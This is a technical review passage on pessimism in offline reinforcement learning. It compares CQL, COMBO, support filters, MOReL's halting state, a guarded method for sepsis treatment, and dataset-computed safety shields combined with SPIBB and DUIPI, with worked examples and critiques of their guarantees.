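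CQL does better if the analyst lowers α as data accumulate, which the theory permits. Suppose α is just large enough for the penalty on always taking B to cover the Hoeffding radius of B's reward. The robot then always takes B once the data include 37 trips through B out of 370 in all. Lowering α is only a partial remedy in a problem with many states, because the same α applies to all of them. States with little data can force α to be large if it is to satisfy the theorem, which makes the penalty unnecessarily large in well-sampled states.

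Analysts rarely set α from the theorem. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they often fix it between 1 and 10 or have it adjusted automatically until the gap between the values of penalized and recorded actions reaches a chosen size. Because α is measured in the same units as reward, a value that mildly discourages untried actions in one problem can effectively rule them out in another. For a similar reason, one NeurIPS reviewer doubted that any single value would work well in general. The reviewer also noted that automatic adjustment means choosing a target gap instead of α, which is also difficult.

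### States that the data never reached

CQL penalizes actions only in states that the dataset contains. This is enough during training, because every target uses the value of a recorded next state. But the learned policy can reach new states when it runs. A car that has learned from careful drivers may drift onto the shoulder, where none of them ever drove. The network can only extrapolate the values there, and CQL has not directly penalized any action. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between training and use.

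Li, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with the Unknown*, extend the penalty to states absent from the dataset. Their algorithm, PessORL, lowers high values at these states. It aims to keep the learned value below the true one everywhere and lead the agent back to familiar states. They report better results on several benchmark tasks than methods that deal only with untried actions. A drawback is that good routes through unfamiliar states lose value along with bad ones.

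A different solution is to generate the missing states. Yu, Kumar and colleagues, in *COMBO*, train a model of the environment on the dataset and let the current policy act in it, starting from recorded states. Their objective lowers values on the simulated state-action pairs and raises them on the recorded ones. The squared term uses both, with a share f of real transitions and 1 − f of simulated ones. For a finite table, the penalty on a pair is

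α · ( ρ(s,a) − d(s,a) ) / ( f·d(s,a) + (1−f)·ρ(s,a) )

where ρ(s,a) is the pair's share of the simulated data, d(s,a) is its share of the real data, and the same simulations serve for the penalty and for the squared term. For an untried pair, d(s,a) is 0 and the penalty is α/(1−f), which is 2α if half the transitions are real. Under CQL it would be unlimited. COMBO can afford a finite penalty because the simulated transitions supply a target for the pair, but that target is only as good as the learned model.

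For large enough α, COMBO underestimates the policy's value on average over the starting states, though it may overestimate the value of individual states. Its bound on the loss relative to the behavior policy has a sampling-error term multiplied by f and a model-bias term multiplied by 1 − f. Yu and colleagues also prove that COMBO's values on the dataset are at least as high as CQL's if the average of π(a|s)/b(a|s) over the simulated state-action pairs is no larger than its average over recorded states with actions drawn from the learned policy.

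### Evidence of excess conservatism

When CQL appeared, it did much better than earlier methods on datasets that mix good and bad behavior. Kumar and colleagues tested it on D4RL, a collection of fixed datasets for simulated robots, with scores normalized so that an expert gets about 100. On a walking task with both random and expert data, CQL scored 91.1, while the best earlier method scored 2.7. On datasets from a single policy, CQL was usually close to the best earlier method. The scores are averages of four runs reported without any measure of spread, which one NeurIPS reviewer criticized. They are now mainly of historical interest.

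The same experiments measured how pessimistic the values were. On three datasets for a hopping robot, CQL's estimates fell short of the policy's actual return by 43, 11 and 7. Without its second term, CQL's estimates fell short by 151, 23 and 157. A common alternative, the lowest estimate from a group of 20 networks, was too high by about 2,500 to 885,000. CQL prevents runaway overestimation, and its second term removes much of the unnecessary pessimism.

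Pessimism does damage when it penalizes a rare good action more than a common poor one. Underestimation alone does not show that a method discards good behavior, because underrating every action in a state by 43 leaves their ranking unchanged. Kumar and colleagues compared the values of recorded actions with the highest value among randomly drawn ones, and CQL usually rated the recorded actions higher. This preference is right for expert data, but RankQ criticizes CQL for applying it regardless of the quality of the recorded actions.

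Yu and colleagues tested what happens when good behavior differs from recorded behavior. They took data from a simulated two-legged robot that had learned to run, and changed the rewards to favor jumping high. They similarly rewarded a four-legged robot for running at an angle, and a robot arm that had learned to open a door for closing it.

| Task | Average in the data | Best episode in the data | CQL | COMBO |
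|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping, return | −1,023 | 1,809 | 741 | 5,309 |
| Running at an angle, return | 867 | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,777 |
| Closing the door, success rate | 5% | 100% | 36.7% | 98.3% |

*CQL and COMBO results are averages over six runs, from Yu and colleagues.*

On the jumping task, CQL did worse than the best episode in its training data. Yu and colleagues attribute COMBO's advantage to its milder conservatism, but COMBO also trains on simulated data that CQL lacks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. MOPO and MOReL, which also learn a model of the environment, beat CQL on all three tasks, although they use a different kind of pessimism based on estimates of the model's error. The simulated data therefore probably account for part of COMBO's advantage. On the angle task, CQL scored slightly above the best recorded episode, so its penalty doesn't always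 prevent it from improving on the data.

Several later methods keep CQL's objective but try to limit its excess pessimism. Kim and Oh (2026), in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, count *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) among these methods. The 2022 method estimates the behavior policy to decide how to treat untried actions, which Kim and Oh consider a weakness because the estimate may not match the dataset.

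Calibrated Q-learning, or Cal-QL, sets a floor below which the penalty can't push the learned values. The floor matters most when the agent keeps learning by trial and error after offline training. If all its values are far too low, almost any new action will bring more reward than the agent predicts for familiar ones, and it may abandon good behavior for a mediocre new action. RankQ credits Cal-QL with keeping potentially good actions from being suppressed too much, but finds that it still prefers recorded actions uniformly. RankQ trains the Q-function to rank successful actions above several kinds of worse actions, including random ones.

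Kim and Oh's method, CPQL, changes the target instead of the penalty. Ordinary Q-learning uses one recorded step and then its own estimate, while CPQL averages over longer stretches of recorded behavior, with a parameter λ that sets how much weight the longer ones get. The resulting values are those of a mixed policy that follows the behavior policy with probability λ and the learned policy otherwise. Since CQL's penalty averages to 0 over the behavior policy's actions, the mixed policy's average penalty in a state is (1−λ)·α·D(s), half of CQL's if λ is 0.5. CPQL also biases its estimates toward the value of the recorded behavior, which is a drawback if that behavior was poor.

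On D4RL, Kim and Oh report that CPQL consistently and significantly outperforms earlier methods that look one step ahead, a group that includes CQL. They also report that CPQL works over a wide range of α, whereas earlier studies found CQL highly sensitive to α. CQL is thus no longer among the strongest methods on the benchmark where it became known, but researchers still build on it. *ANCHOR* (2026), a method for moving from offline training to learning by trial and error, uses CQL as its base algorithm.

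In *Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) question whether the penalty on an action should depend on how often it appears in the data. An action may be missing because the demonstrators were unskilled, even though it leads to a state that the data cover well. Such an action could connect the good first half of one recorded attempt to the good second half of another. Jiang and colleagues therefore accept an untried action if the states it leads to lie within the range of the dataset. But the dataset doesn't record the outcome of an untried action, so the agent has to predict it from similar actions.

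## Removing untried actions with support filters and halting states

Pessimistic value iteration and CQL keep every action but lower the values of those with little data. In *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020), Liu, Agarwal and colleagues instead remove state-action pairs with little data, much as a shield blocks an action. MOReL does the same inside a learned model of the environment. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) groups both methods as truncation methods because they sort pairs into known and unknown instead of giving each pair its own penalty.

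### A filter on each pair's share of the data

Liu and colleagues start from μ(s,a), the probability that a transition in the dataset comes from the pair (s,a). They estimate it from the data and choose a threshold b. The filter ζ(s,a) is 1 if the estimate is at least b, and 0 otherwise. The filtered Bellman backup is

r(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of ζ(s′,a′) · Q(s′,a′) ]

Multiplying by ζ leaves the value of a covered pair unchanged and sets the value of any other pair to 0, the lowest possible return if rewards are never negative. The agent also uses the filtered values to choose actions, so it prefers any covered action with a positive value to a removed one. Liu and colleagues call this algorithm Pessimistic Q Iteration. Their other algorithm, Pessimistic Policy Iteration, applies the same filter while evaluating one policy at a time and has a somewhat stronger guarantee.

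For a finite table with n transitions, they suggest setting b to n₀/n, where n₀ is the number of samples the analyst considers enough for a reliable estimate. The filter then requires N(s,a) ≥ n₀. With n₀ at 10, the value in their small examples, the robot at the junction takes corridor B after ten trips, whether those trips averaged a reward of 1 or 0.6. Pessimistic value iteration needs eight trips if the average is 1 and 185 if it is 0.6. The filter doesn't account for how close the decision is, and once a pair passes, the agent uses its plain average.

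The guarantee for Pessimistic Policy Iteration holds against every comparator policy that rarely uses removed pairs. If ε is the share of its time that the comparator spends at removed pairs, counting later steps for less, the agent's loss relative to it is at most of the order

C·V / ((1−γ)³·√n) + V·ε/(1−γ)

apart from a logarithmic factor and errors in fitting the values and estimating μ. Here V is the largest possible return, and C is U/b, where U limits how likely any policy is to be at any one pair at a given step. If the best policy stays within the covered pairs, the agent comes close to it. Otherwise the agent comes close to the best policy that does stay within them. With rewards between 0 and 1, the second term equals ε/(1−γ)², the same price that pessimistic value iteration pays for uncovered pairs.

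This guarantee doesn't fit well with the simple count rule. If b is fixed, the first term shrinks as data accumulate, but a pair needs b·n occurrences to pass the filter. With b at 0.001, a pair needs 10 occurrences among 10,000 transitions and 1,000 among a million, so an action whose share is below b is excluded however many times it has been tried. If b is set to n₀/n, the requirement stays at n₀, but C grows in proportion to n and the first term grows as √n/n₀. The bound then improves with more data only if the analyst raises n₀ faster than √n.

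Liu and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated cart that balances a pole, using 10,000 transitions and 10,000 discretized states. The behavior policy was nearly optimal except for random actions, which it took between 10 and 90 percent of the time. At every level of randomness, Pessimistic Q Iteration did about as well as or better than both copying the behavior policy and Q-iteration without a filter. It needed a lower threshold when the behavior policy was more random. Liu and colleagues explain that exploration spreads the data over more state-action pairs, so each pair's share falls and the same threshold removes more of them. A fixed threshold can therefore remove more good actions when the dataset is more varied, even though such a dataset should be more useful.

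Their rule of thumb is to use the largest threshold b that still keeps a significant fraction of the pairs. They also suggest checking how often the learned policy's actions pass the filter in recorded states, and lowering b if they rarely do. But the published results use the best of three thresholds for each dataset, and an analyst who can't run the policies wouldn't know which threshold was best.

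### Why filtering on action probability fails

BCQ, an earlier method, also filters actions, but it uses b(a|s), the same share of visits that CQL's penalty uses. Liu and colleagues use a "combination lock" to show why this isn't enough. The agent has to make a sequence of correct choices in a ten-step episode to reach the best state. If the behavior policy takes each of two actions half the time, every action looks well covered, but any given sequence of ten choices occurs in only about one episode in 1,000.

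A state deep in the lock may therefore appear only once in the dataset, so the action recorded there has b(a|s) = 1. A filter on action probability accepts that action, and Q-learning propagates a value based on one possibly lucky outcome back to the start. The filter on μ(s,a) removes the state-action pair because the state itself is rare. In the simulations, both of Liu and colleagues' algorithms found the best policy when the data covered it, while the methods that filter on action probability did badly.

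More data can temporarily worsen performance. In another example, rare transitions began to appear as the dataset grew, and the rival methods relied on them after too few observations. SPIBB did too, even though it falls back on the behavior policy for poorly covered pairs, because here it had to estimate that policy from the same scarce data. All the methods recovered once the dataset was very large.

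Liu and colleagues also added a state filter to BCQ and tested it on D4RL. The filter removed only the least typical 2 percent of recorded states. The score rose from 54.5 to 75.2 for a hopping robot and from 53.1 to 68.1 for a walking one, but fell from 40.7 to 38.4 for a running one. They also changed how BCQ computes its targets, so the filter may not account for the whole difference.

### MOReL and the halting state

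Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, put the restriction into a model of the environment:

1. They fit a transition model P̂ to the dataset.
2. They label a pair "known" if they can guarantee that P̂(·|s,a) is within α of the true distribution. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. All other pairs are "unknown".
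3. They build a pessimistic MDP in which known pairs follow P̂ and earn their usual reward. Unknown pairs lead with certainty to an extra state called HALT, which has no exit and gives a reward of −κ at every step.
4. They look for the policy with the highest return in this pessimistic MDP.

An untried pair can be known, because a model may predict its outcome accurately from similar pairs. The label depends on what the analyst can guarantee, so a pair may be unknown even when the model predicts its outcome correctly. Suppose corridor B can end only at the goal or in a violation, and α is 0.1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the robot needs 185 trips without a violation to guarantee accuracy within α. Until then, MOReL treats B like the untried corridor C.

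Kidambi and colleagues prove that no policy's return in the pessimistic MDP exceeds its true return by more than the model error allows. Suppose that planning is perfect, the distribution of starting states is known, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and HALT gives 0. Their bound on the loss relative to a comparator then becomes

loss ≤ 2γα/(1−γ)² + E[γ^T]/(1−γ)

where T is the number of steps before the comparator first takes an unknown pair in the real environment. Apart from model error, the comparator does equally well in both environments until step T. From then on it can lose at most the whole remaining return of 1/(1−γ), discounted by γ^T.

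When γ is 0.99 and returns can reach 100, a comparator policy that always meets an unknown state-action pair at step 10 adds 90 to the bound. Meeting one at step 100 adds 37, and meeting one at step 500 adds 0.7.

A bound based on when a policy first reaches an unknown pair can be much tighter than one based on the share of time it spends at unknown pairs. Suppose the best policy starts in an unknown region 1 percent of the time and then stays there. The bound for uncovered pairs in pessimistic value iteration is then the full 100, while MOReL's is 1 plus model error. Kidambi and colleagues construct problems in which no offline algorithm can do much better than MOReL's bound, even with unlimited data.

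The model-error term is more demanding. With γ at 0.99, the bound is vacuous unless α is below about 0.005. Even for a state-action pair with only two possible outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 74,000 observations for that accuracy. Pessimistic value iteration doesn't need such accurate transition probabilities.

In practice, nobody can measure the distance to the true distribution, so Kidambi and colleagues train four neural networks on the same data and label a state-action pair unknown if any two of their predictions differ by more than a threshold. The theoretical guarantee doesn't apply to this test, because the networks can all make similar wrong predictions.

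MOReL nevertheless did well on D4RL. Its average score over 12 datasets was 64.4, compared with 54.9 for CQL and 36.6 for MOPO, which subtracts a graded penalty for model uncertainty. Its biggest lead over CQL was 93.6 to 48.6, on one of the datasets for the hopping robot, but CQL did better on all four datasets for the running robot. In a separate test, the policy that produced the hopping data had a return of about 1,200, and MOReL learned one with a return of 3,642, so removing unknown pairs didn't confine it to the recorded behavior. When Kidambi and colleagues planned in the learned model without a halting state, performance often got worse after a few hundred updates. But they chose MOReL's settings using trial runs in the real environment, which a strictly offline analyst couldn't do.

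*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls MOReL the canonical method for penalizing a learned model's predictions outside the data. Newer methods still use MOReL's construction. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses it with a halting state whose reward is 0 instead of a large negative number.

### Halting states and unsafe states

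The model behind a probabilistic shield often contains an unsafe state with no exit, called a sink, and the shield limits the probability of reaching it. HALT also has no exit. If entering HALT gives a reward of −1, all other rewards are 0 and there is no discounting, a policy's expected return is minus its probability of ever reaching HALT. A shield with HALT as its sink would compare that probability with its threshold θ. A shield that assumes the worst about a pair with no data must treat it as certain to lead to the sink, just as an unknown pair leads to HALT.

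MOReL and a shield stop behaving alike when the agent has to weigh risk against reward. Suppose a robot can take a safe route that returns 50, or a risky one that returns 100 unless it leads to an unknown pair, which happens with probability p. If HALT is worth 0, MOReL takes the risky route whenever p is below 50 percent, while a shield with θ at 0.05 blocks it when p is above 5 percent. For MOReL to switch routes at 5 percent as well, HALT would have to be worth −900. But if the safe route returned only 10, the same penalty would let the robot accept a risk of up to 9 percent. No finite penalty reproduces one value of θ in every situation, because the risk MOReL accepts depends on the rewards available.

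Kidambi and colleagues used modest penalties in their experiments. When a simulated trajectory reached an unknown pair, they ended it and assigned a single reward equal to the lowest reward in the dataset minus 50 for the hopping robot, or minus 100 for a four-legged one. A one-time penalty can make halting attractive. If the lowest reward is −1 and the final reward is −51, an agent facing 100 more steps at −1 each does better by seeking out an unknown pair. A halting state worth 0 has the same problem whenever rewards can be negative.

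MOReL sends a state-action pair to HALT when the dataset has too little data on it, whether or not the action is harmful. If the dataset clearly shows that an action causes crashes, the pair is known, and MOReL avoids it only if crashes lower the reward. The halting state also exists only during planning. Once the policy is in use, nothing stops it from taking an unknown pair, whereas a shield checks each action as the agent runs.

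### A guardian for sepsis treatment

*Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a constraint and treats physical harm separately. Its method, OGSRL, first trains a classifier, the "guardian", to mark state-action pairs outside the region covered by the data. It then looks for the policy with the highest reward in a learned model, with one constraint on the expected discounted number of visits to pairs outside the region and others on safety costs such as low blood oxygen. The guardian covers states as well as actions because, as Yan and colleagues point out, even a familiar action can lead to an unfamiliar state.

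The limit on visits works much like a violation threshold, where the violation is leaving the data. Leaving the region within H steps adds at least γ^H to the discounted count, so the probability of doing so is at most the limit divided by γ^H. With γ at 0.99 and 18 steps, a limit of 0.042 keeps this probability to about 5 percent. Unlike MOReL's penalty, the limit holds no matter how much reward lies outside the region. Yan and colleagues compare the guardian to a shield, but note that it restricts policies during training instead of correcting actions during deployment.

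According to their theory, the learned policy will, with high probability, stay within the data for H steps, meet the safety constraints and come close to what the abstract calls "the best possible policy supported by the data". The formal theorem instead compares it with the best safe policy overall. That can't be right in general, since the guardian may exclude that policy.

The theory's sample sizes are also doubtful. The May 2025 preprint requires more than √( ln(1/δ) / (2g) ) samples for the guardian, where g is the gap between two coverage levels. By this formula, 13 samples would be enough to outline a region in 15 dimensions when δ is 0.05 and g is 0.01. Hoeffding's inequality, the usual basis for such results, would give ln(1/δ)/(2g²), or about 15,000, so the printed formula is probably wrong.

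The bound for the transition model has the opposite problem. It assumes a method that smooths the recorded transitions over a width h. With 13 state variables and two treatment variables, the bound contains the term 1/√(N·h²⁸). If h is 0.5, N must be about 270 million for N·h²⁸ to reach even 1.

Yan and colleagues tested OGSRL on 18,923 intensive-care stays of sepsis patients in the MIMIC-III database. They used up to 72 hours of each stay, split into four-hour steps, for a total of at most about 340,000 steps. At each step the policy sets the doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 divided by the SOFA score, which measures organ failure. The safety constraints concern oxygen saturation below 92 percent and urine output below 0.5 milliliters per kilogram per hour.

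They tested four algorithms, each with and without the guardian. OGSRL is one of the versions with the guardian, and the other seven versions served as baselines.

| Algorithm | Mean reward without guardian | Mean reward with guardian | Estimated mortality without guardian | Estimated mortality with guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 93.3 | 110.3 | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| CCQL, a variant of CQL | 87.6 | 108.4 | 4.8% | 5.2% |
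| MB-TRPO, which plans in a learned model | 7.4 | 112.3 | Not available | 2.3% |
| MB-CPO, which adds safety constraints | 7.7 | 111.0 | Not available | 1.4% (OGSRL) |

*For the clinicians' own decisions, the mean reward was 73.5 and estimated mortality was 6.3 percent. Data from Yan and colleagues.*

Yan and colleagues highlight that OGSRL's reward is 51 percent higher than the clinicians' and its estimated mortality is 78 percent lower. The guardian matters most for the algorithms that plan in a learned model, which fail almost completely without it. For CQL and its variant, it raises both the reward and the estimated mortality, so a higher reward here doesn't always mean fewer predicted deaths. The safety constraints also help. OGSRL reduces low urine output more than any other method, and low oxygen saturation more than all but one.

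No patient received any of these treatments, so the mortality figures are estimates from past records. Those records also contain few or no outcomes for the treatments the guardian excludes, so they can't show whether one of those would have been better.

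## A safety shield computed from a fixed dataset

OGSRL uses a guardian to mark what lies outside the data and separate constraints to deal with physical harm. Galesloot and colleagues use one shield for both. It blocks an action unless the dataset and a map of the possible transitions show that the agent can still reach its goal without entering an unsafe state.

The shield is computed before deployment, and the agent learns only from the actions it allows. The trained policy never takes a blocked action, so its actions don't need to be checked while it runs.

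### From counts to an interval MDP

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, build one from counts, and Galesloot and colleagues follow a similar recipe. Both assume that the analyst knows the transition graph, meaning which next states can follow each state-action pair, but not how likely each one is. For a pair (s,a) with m possible next states, the recipe has three steps:

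1. Estimate the probability of each next state s′ as p̂ = (N(s,a,s′) + α − 1) / (N(s,a) + m(α − 1)), where N(s,a,s′) counts how often s′ followed the pair. This amounts to adding α − 1 imaginary observations of every possible outcome.
2. Compute the Hoeffding radius η for N(s,a) measurements, using a failure probability δ_T equal to the total δ divided by the number of transitions in the graph.
3. Let the interval run from p̂ − η to p̂ + η, but cut it off at 1 above and at a tiny positive number ξ below. In the experiments ξ is 10⁻⁸.

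With probability at least 1 − δ, all the intervals contain their true probabilities at once. Dividing δ among the transitions requires fairly little extra data. In a problem with 800 transitions and δ at 0.1, each interval can have a failure probability of at most 0.000125. Reaching a given radius then takes about 2.6 times as many observations as it would with a failure probability of 0.05.

### The worst-case probability of arriving safely

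Let σ(s) be the probability of reaching a target state from s without first entering an unsafe one, if the agent acts as safely as possible and the transition probabilities are the worst that the intervals permit. It is 1 in target states and 0 in unsafe states. Everywhere else,

σ(s) = max over a of σ(s,a)

σ(s,a) = min over P in the intervals of Σ P(s′) · σ(s′)

This is the Bellman equation without rewards or discounting, but with a minimum added inside. The shield allows action a in state s if σ(s,a) > 1 − θ, that is, if the worst-case probability of a violation is below θ.

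*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes a quick way to find the minimum. The method first assigns every next state the lower end of its probability interval. It then distributes the remaining probability, starting with the next state that has the lowest σ and filling each interval to its upper end before moving to the next.

For example, suppose an action can lead to an unsafe state, to a state with σ = 0.9 or to the target. The estimated probabilities are 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60, and the radius is 0.10. The lower ends of the intervals are about 0, 0.25 and 0.50, which leaves 0.25 to assign. The worst case assigns 0.15 of this to the unsafe state and 0.10 to the state with σ = 0.9. The probabilities become 0.15, 0.35 and 0.50, so σ is 0.35 · 0.9 + 0.50 = 0.815. The violation probability is therefore 18.5 percent, compared with 8.5 percent under the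 estimates alone. With θ at 0.10, the shield blocks the action only because of the uncertainty in the estimates.

The calculation is fast because it treats each state-action pair separately. According to Suilen, Badings and colleagues, evaluating a policy can become NP-hard if the uncertainties of different pairs depend on one another. But treating the pairs separately also lets every estimate in the model err in the harmful direction at once.

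Working step by step can also discard evidence about whole trajectories. In *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement*, Sharma, Benac and colleagues (2024) describe an action that leads into a "forest" of good states, each rare in the data. They use this example to criticize the filter of Liu and colleagues, which rejects the action even though the dataset contains many trials of it.

The same can happen to the shield. For example, 1,000 recorded trips might start with the same action and all end safely, but pass through 500 different intermediate states with two visits each. Two visits give the shield almost no information about a state, so if every intermediate state has a possible unsafe successor, the action's worst-case probability of staying safe is close to 0. Yet Hoeffding's inequality, applied to all 1,000 trips together, would put the violation probability below 5 percent with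 95 percent confidence. Sharma and colleagues' method skips over rarely visited states and estimates what happens between the well-visited ones.

### What the theorem guarantees

Galesloot and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, an action the shield allows has a true violation probability of at most θ, provided the agent takes the safest actions afterwards. They reason that if all the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the true MDP is one of the models over which the minimum is taken. The minimum then can't exceed the true probability of arriving safely, so an action that passes in the worst case also passes in the true MDP.

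The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

- The analyst knows the transition graph. Their abstract mentions only the dataset and the safe and unsafe states, but the method needs the graph as well. If the graph leaves out a transition that can really happen, the interval MDP doesn't contain the true one and the proof fails.
- The analyst knows which states are unsafe and which are targets.
- Every state has at least one action that passes at θ.

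The theorem is also one-sided because it limits how often the shield allows an action that is too dangerous, but not how often it blocks a safe one. Pessimistic value iteration has a bound on the reward lost relative to any well-covered policy, but the shield has no comparable bound. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that their shield can be more conservative than one computed from the true probabilities. The threshold applies separately in each state, so the total risk of a policy that takes several permitted risks in a row can exceed θ.

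### What happens to an untried action

For an untried state-action pair, the radius is infinite and each interval runs from ξ to 1. If the pair has several possible next states, the worst case puts almost all the probability on the most dangerous one, so the shield blocks the action unless every possible next state is safe enough. If only one next state is possible, its probability must be 1 even without data.

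The graph can therefore show that an untried action is safe. On slippery ice, a step is safe if none of the possible slips ends in a hole. Because ξ is positive, the agent can't slide in circles forever, even in the worst case. If the agent can avoid the holes whichever way it slips, and a path to the goal always remains open, then σ is 1 even without data. Pessimistic value iteration, CQL and the support filter don't use this knowledge, so they lower the value of an untried action or remove it even if it can't do harm.

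With small datasets, many states have no action that passes. In those states, Galesloot and colleagues allow the safest action and any other whose σ is within a margin κ of the safest action's σ. If the safest action has σ = 0.60 and κ is 0.05, the shield allows every action with σ of at least 0.55. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar fallback while the agent is still learning.

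This keeps the agent from getting stuck, but the theorem no longer applies in that state. The fallback can also disable the shield where data are scarcest. If every action in a state is untried and could lead straight to an unsafe state, every σ is close to 0. All the actions are then within κ of the safest one, so the shield blocks none of them.

### The shield at the junction

For the robot at the junction, corridor A always passes, because its violation probability is exactly 0. If the robot uses the plain frequency as its estimate (α = 1) and δ_T is 0.05, corridor B's worst-case violation probability after N clean trips is

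√( ln(40) / (2N) )

This falls below θ = 0.05 only after 738 trips. Until then, the robot has to take A and loses 0.5. Corridor C stays blocked permanently because one of its possible next states is unsafe and no trip will narrow its intervals.

By the same formula, pessimistic value iteration needed eight trips. The numbers differ because the radius has to fit within a different margin in each case. B's reward is 0.5 higher than A's, but B's violation probability of 0 is only 0.05 below the threshold. A margin ten times smaller requires 100 times as much data.

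The number of trips needed rises quickly if B has any violations. If 4 percent of its trips ended in a violation, B would still meet the threshold, but the shield would need about 18,400 trips to admit it. The imaginary observations also add a little to the number, so with α at 5, a B with no violations needs 890 trips instead of 738.

Much of this demand comes from Hoeffding's inequality rather than from caution itself. If B's true violation probability were 5 percent, 59 clean trips in a row would already have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring. The 2022 paper by Suilen and colleagues uses a different kind of interval. It starts at 0.0001 to 0.9999, weighted as if it rested on 5 to 10 earlier observations, and moves toward the recorded frequency as data arrive. If all of B's trips arrive in one batch, the upper end drops below 0.05 once the batch contains 95 trips. These intervals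 led to an optimal policy sooner than the alternatives in all the paper's test environments, but they lack Hoeffding's guarantee.

The fallback requires far fewer trips. If A were closed and B had only a few trips, no corridor would pass at θ. With κ at 0.05, the shield would allow both B and C after two clean trips through B, and only B after three or more. So B needs three trips to be preferred over an untried corridor, but 738 to be allowed when a corridor known to be safe is available.

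### Two learners to put behind the shield

Galesloot and colleagues combine the shield with two existing algorithms for "safe policy improvement". In this literature, "safe" means that the new policy is unlikely to get much less reward than the behavior policy, which is also called the baseline. If the baseline regularly crashes, a new policy that imitates it would still count as safe.

*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) divides safe policy improvement algorithms into those that restrict the policy, such as SPIBB, and those that lower the values of uncertain actions, such as DUIPI.

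*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (SPIBB; Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) sets a minimum count, N_min, for each state-action pair in the dataset. For pairs below that count, the new policy copies the baseline policy's probability. It gives the rest of the probability in that state to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. If the baseline takes three actions 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and only the third falls below N_min, SPIBB keeps the third at 20 percent and gives 80 percent to whichever of the other two has the higher estimated value.

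Laroche and colleagues call their method pessimistic, but it treats the baseline's use of a rare action as acceptable rather than assuming the action is bad. A rare action therefore keeps the small probability the baseline gave it, whether it is good or fatal. In a variant, the agent may lower that probability but not raise it. This variant loses the guarantee, but it did better than the original in most of their experiments.

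The guarantee for the original limits the loss relative to the baseline to

( 4V / (1−γ) ) · √( (2/N_min) · ln( 2·S·A·2^S / δ ) )

where V bounds the size of the return, S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Any improvement in the estimated model lowers the bound further. Take 64 states, four actions, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and returns between −1 and 1. To limit the loss to 0.1 by this formula alone, each pair would need about 68 million occurrences before the agent could change anything there. Galesloot and colleagues set N_min to 3 for a problem of this size. Scholl and colleagues, who tested the bounds of several such algorithms, also found that they need huge amounts of data to be useful.

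**DUIPI** works more like pessimistic value iteration. It subtracts a multiple ν of the estimated standard deviation from each action value:

U(s,a) = Q(s,a) − ν · √Var(Q(s,a))

The variance comes from uncertainty about the transition probabilities, the rewards and the values of the next states. DUIPI passes it backward from state to state, as the Bellman equation does with values, and ignores correlations between state-action pairs to save computation.

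If the errors were normally distributed, the true value would lie above U with probability 84 percent for ν = 1 and 52 percent for ν = 0.05. (Both Scholl and colleagues and Galesloot and colleagues print the complement of this probability, which can't be right for a positive penalty.) Galesloot and colleagues use values of ν from 0.05 to 1, so DUIPI is hardly pessimistic in some of their experiments.

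A penalty of this kind doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids untried actions. Scholl and colleagues found that DUIPI sometimes chose state-action pairs that never appeared in the data, because of how it estimates transition probabilities. They added a rule that sets the probability of such actions to 0 wherever possible, and performance improved strongly.

### How the shield changes them

For SPIBB, Galesloot and colleagues first shield the baseline policy by setting the probability of each blocked action to 0 and dividing its former probability equally among the allowed actions. SPIBB then treats blocked state-action pairs like pairs that are rare in the dataset and copies their probabilities from the shielded baseline, so it never takes a blocked action. For DUIPI, they set the value of every blocked action to minus infinity and start learning from the shielded baseline.

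Dividing a blocked action's probability equally can make SPIBB choose rare actions more often. In the example with three actions, suppose the shield blocks the first. Its 50 percent is split in two, so the second action now has 55 percent and the third 45 percent. The third action is still rare in the dataset, so SPIBB has to keep it at 45 percent, more than twice its original share. An untried action that the graph clears can gain probability in the same way, although SPIBB has no evidence about its reward.

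SPIBB's performance guarantee is now relative to the shielded baseline instead of the original one. If the robot's records consist of 500 perfect trips through B, the original baseline always takes B and earns 1. The shield blocks B because 500 trips are too few, so the shielded baseline always takes A and earns 0.5. SPIBB can guarantee only that the robot won't do much worse than 0.5, even though every recorded trip earned 1.

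### Four benchmarks

Galesloot and colleagues compared both algorithms with and without the shield on four simulated tasks, with δ at 0.1.

| Benchmark | States | Task | θ | Heuristic share of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet Chicken | 26 | Keep a boat close to a waterfall without going over | 0.2 | 5% |
| Random MDPs | 50 | Reach a goal state and avoid five traps | 0.2 | 50% |
| Frozen Lake | 64 | Cross slippery ice without falling into a hole | 0.2 | 50% |
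| Pacman | 117,649 | Cross a maze with two randomly moving ghosts | 0.01 | 50% |

*The rest of each baseline consists of random actions. For Random MDPs, Galesloot and colleagues also give the number of states as 100 in one passage.*

They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Each time, they generated a new dataset, estimated the baseline from it, computed a policy and measured that policy's expected return in the true environment. They report the average over all runs and the average over the worst 10. Because each run is scored by expected return, the second average shows the effect of an unlucky dataset, not of chance variation in a policy's returns.

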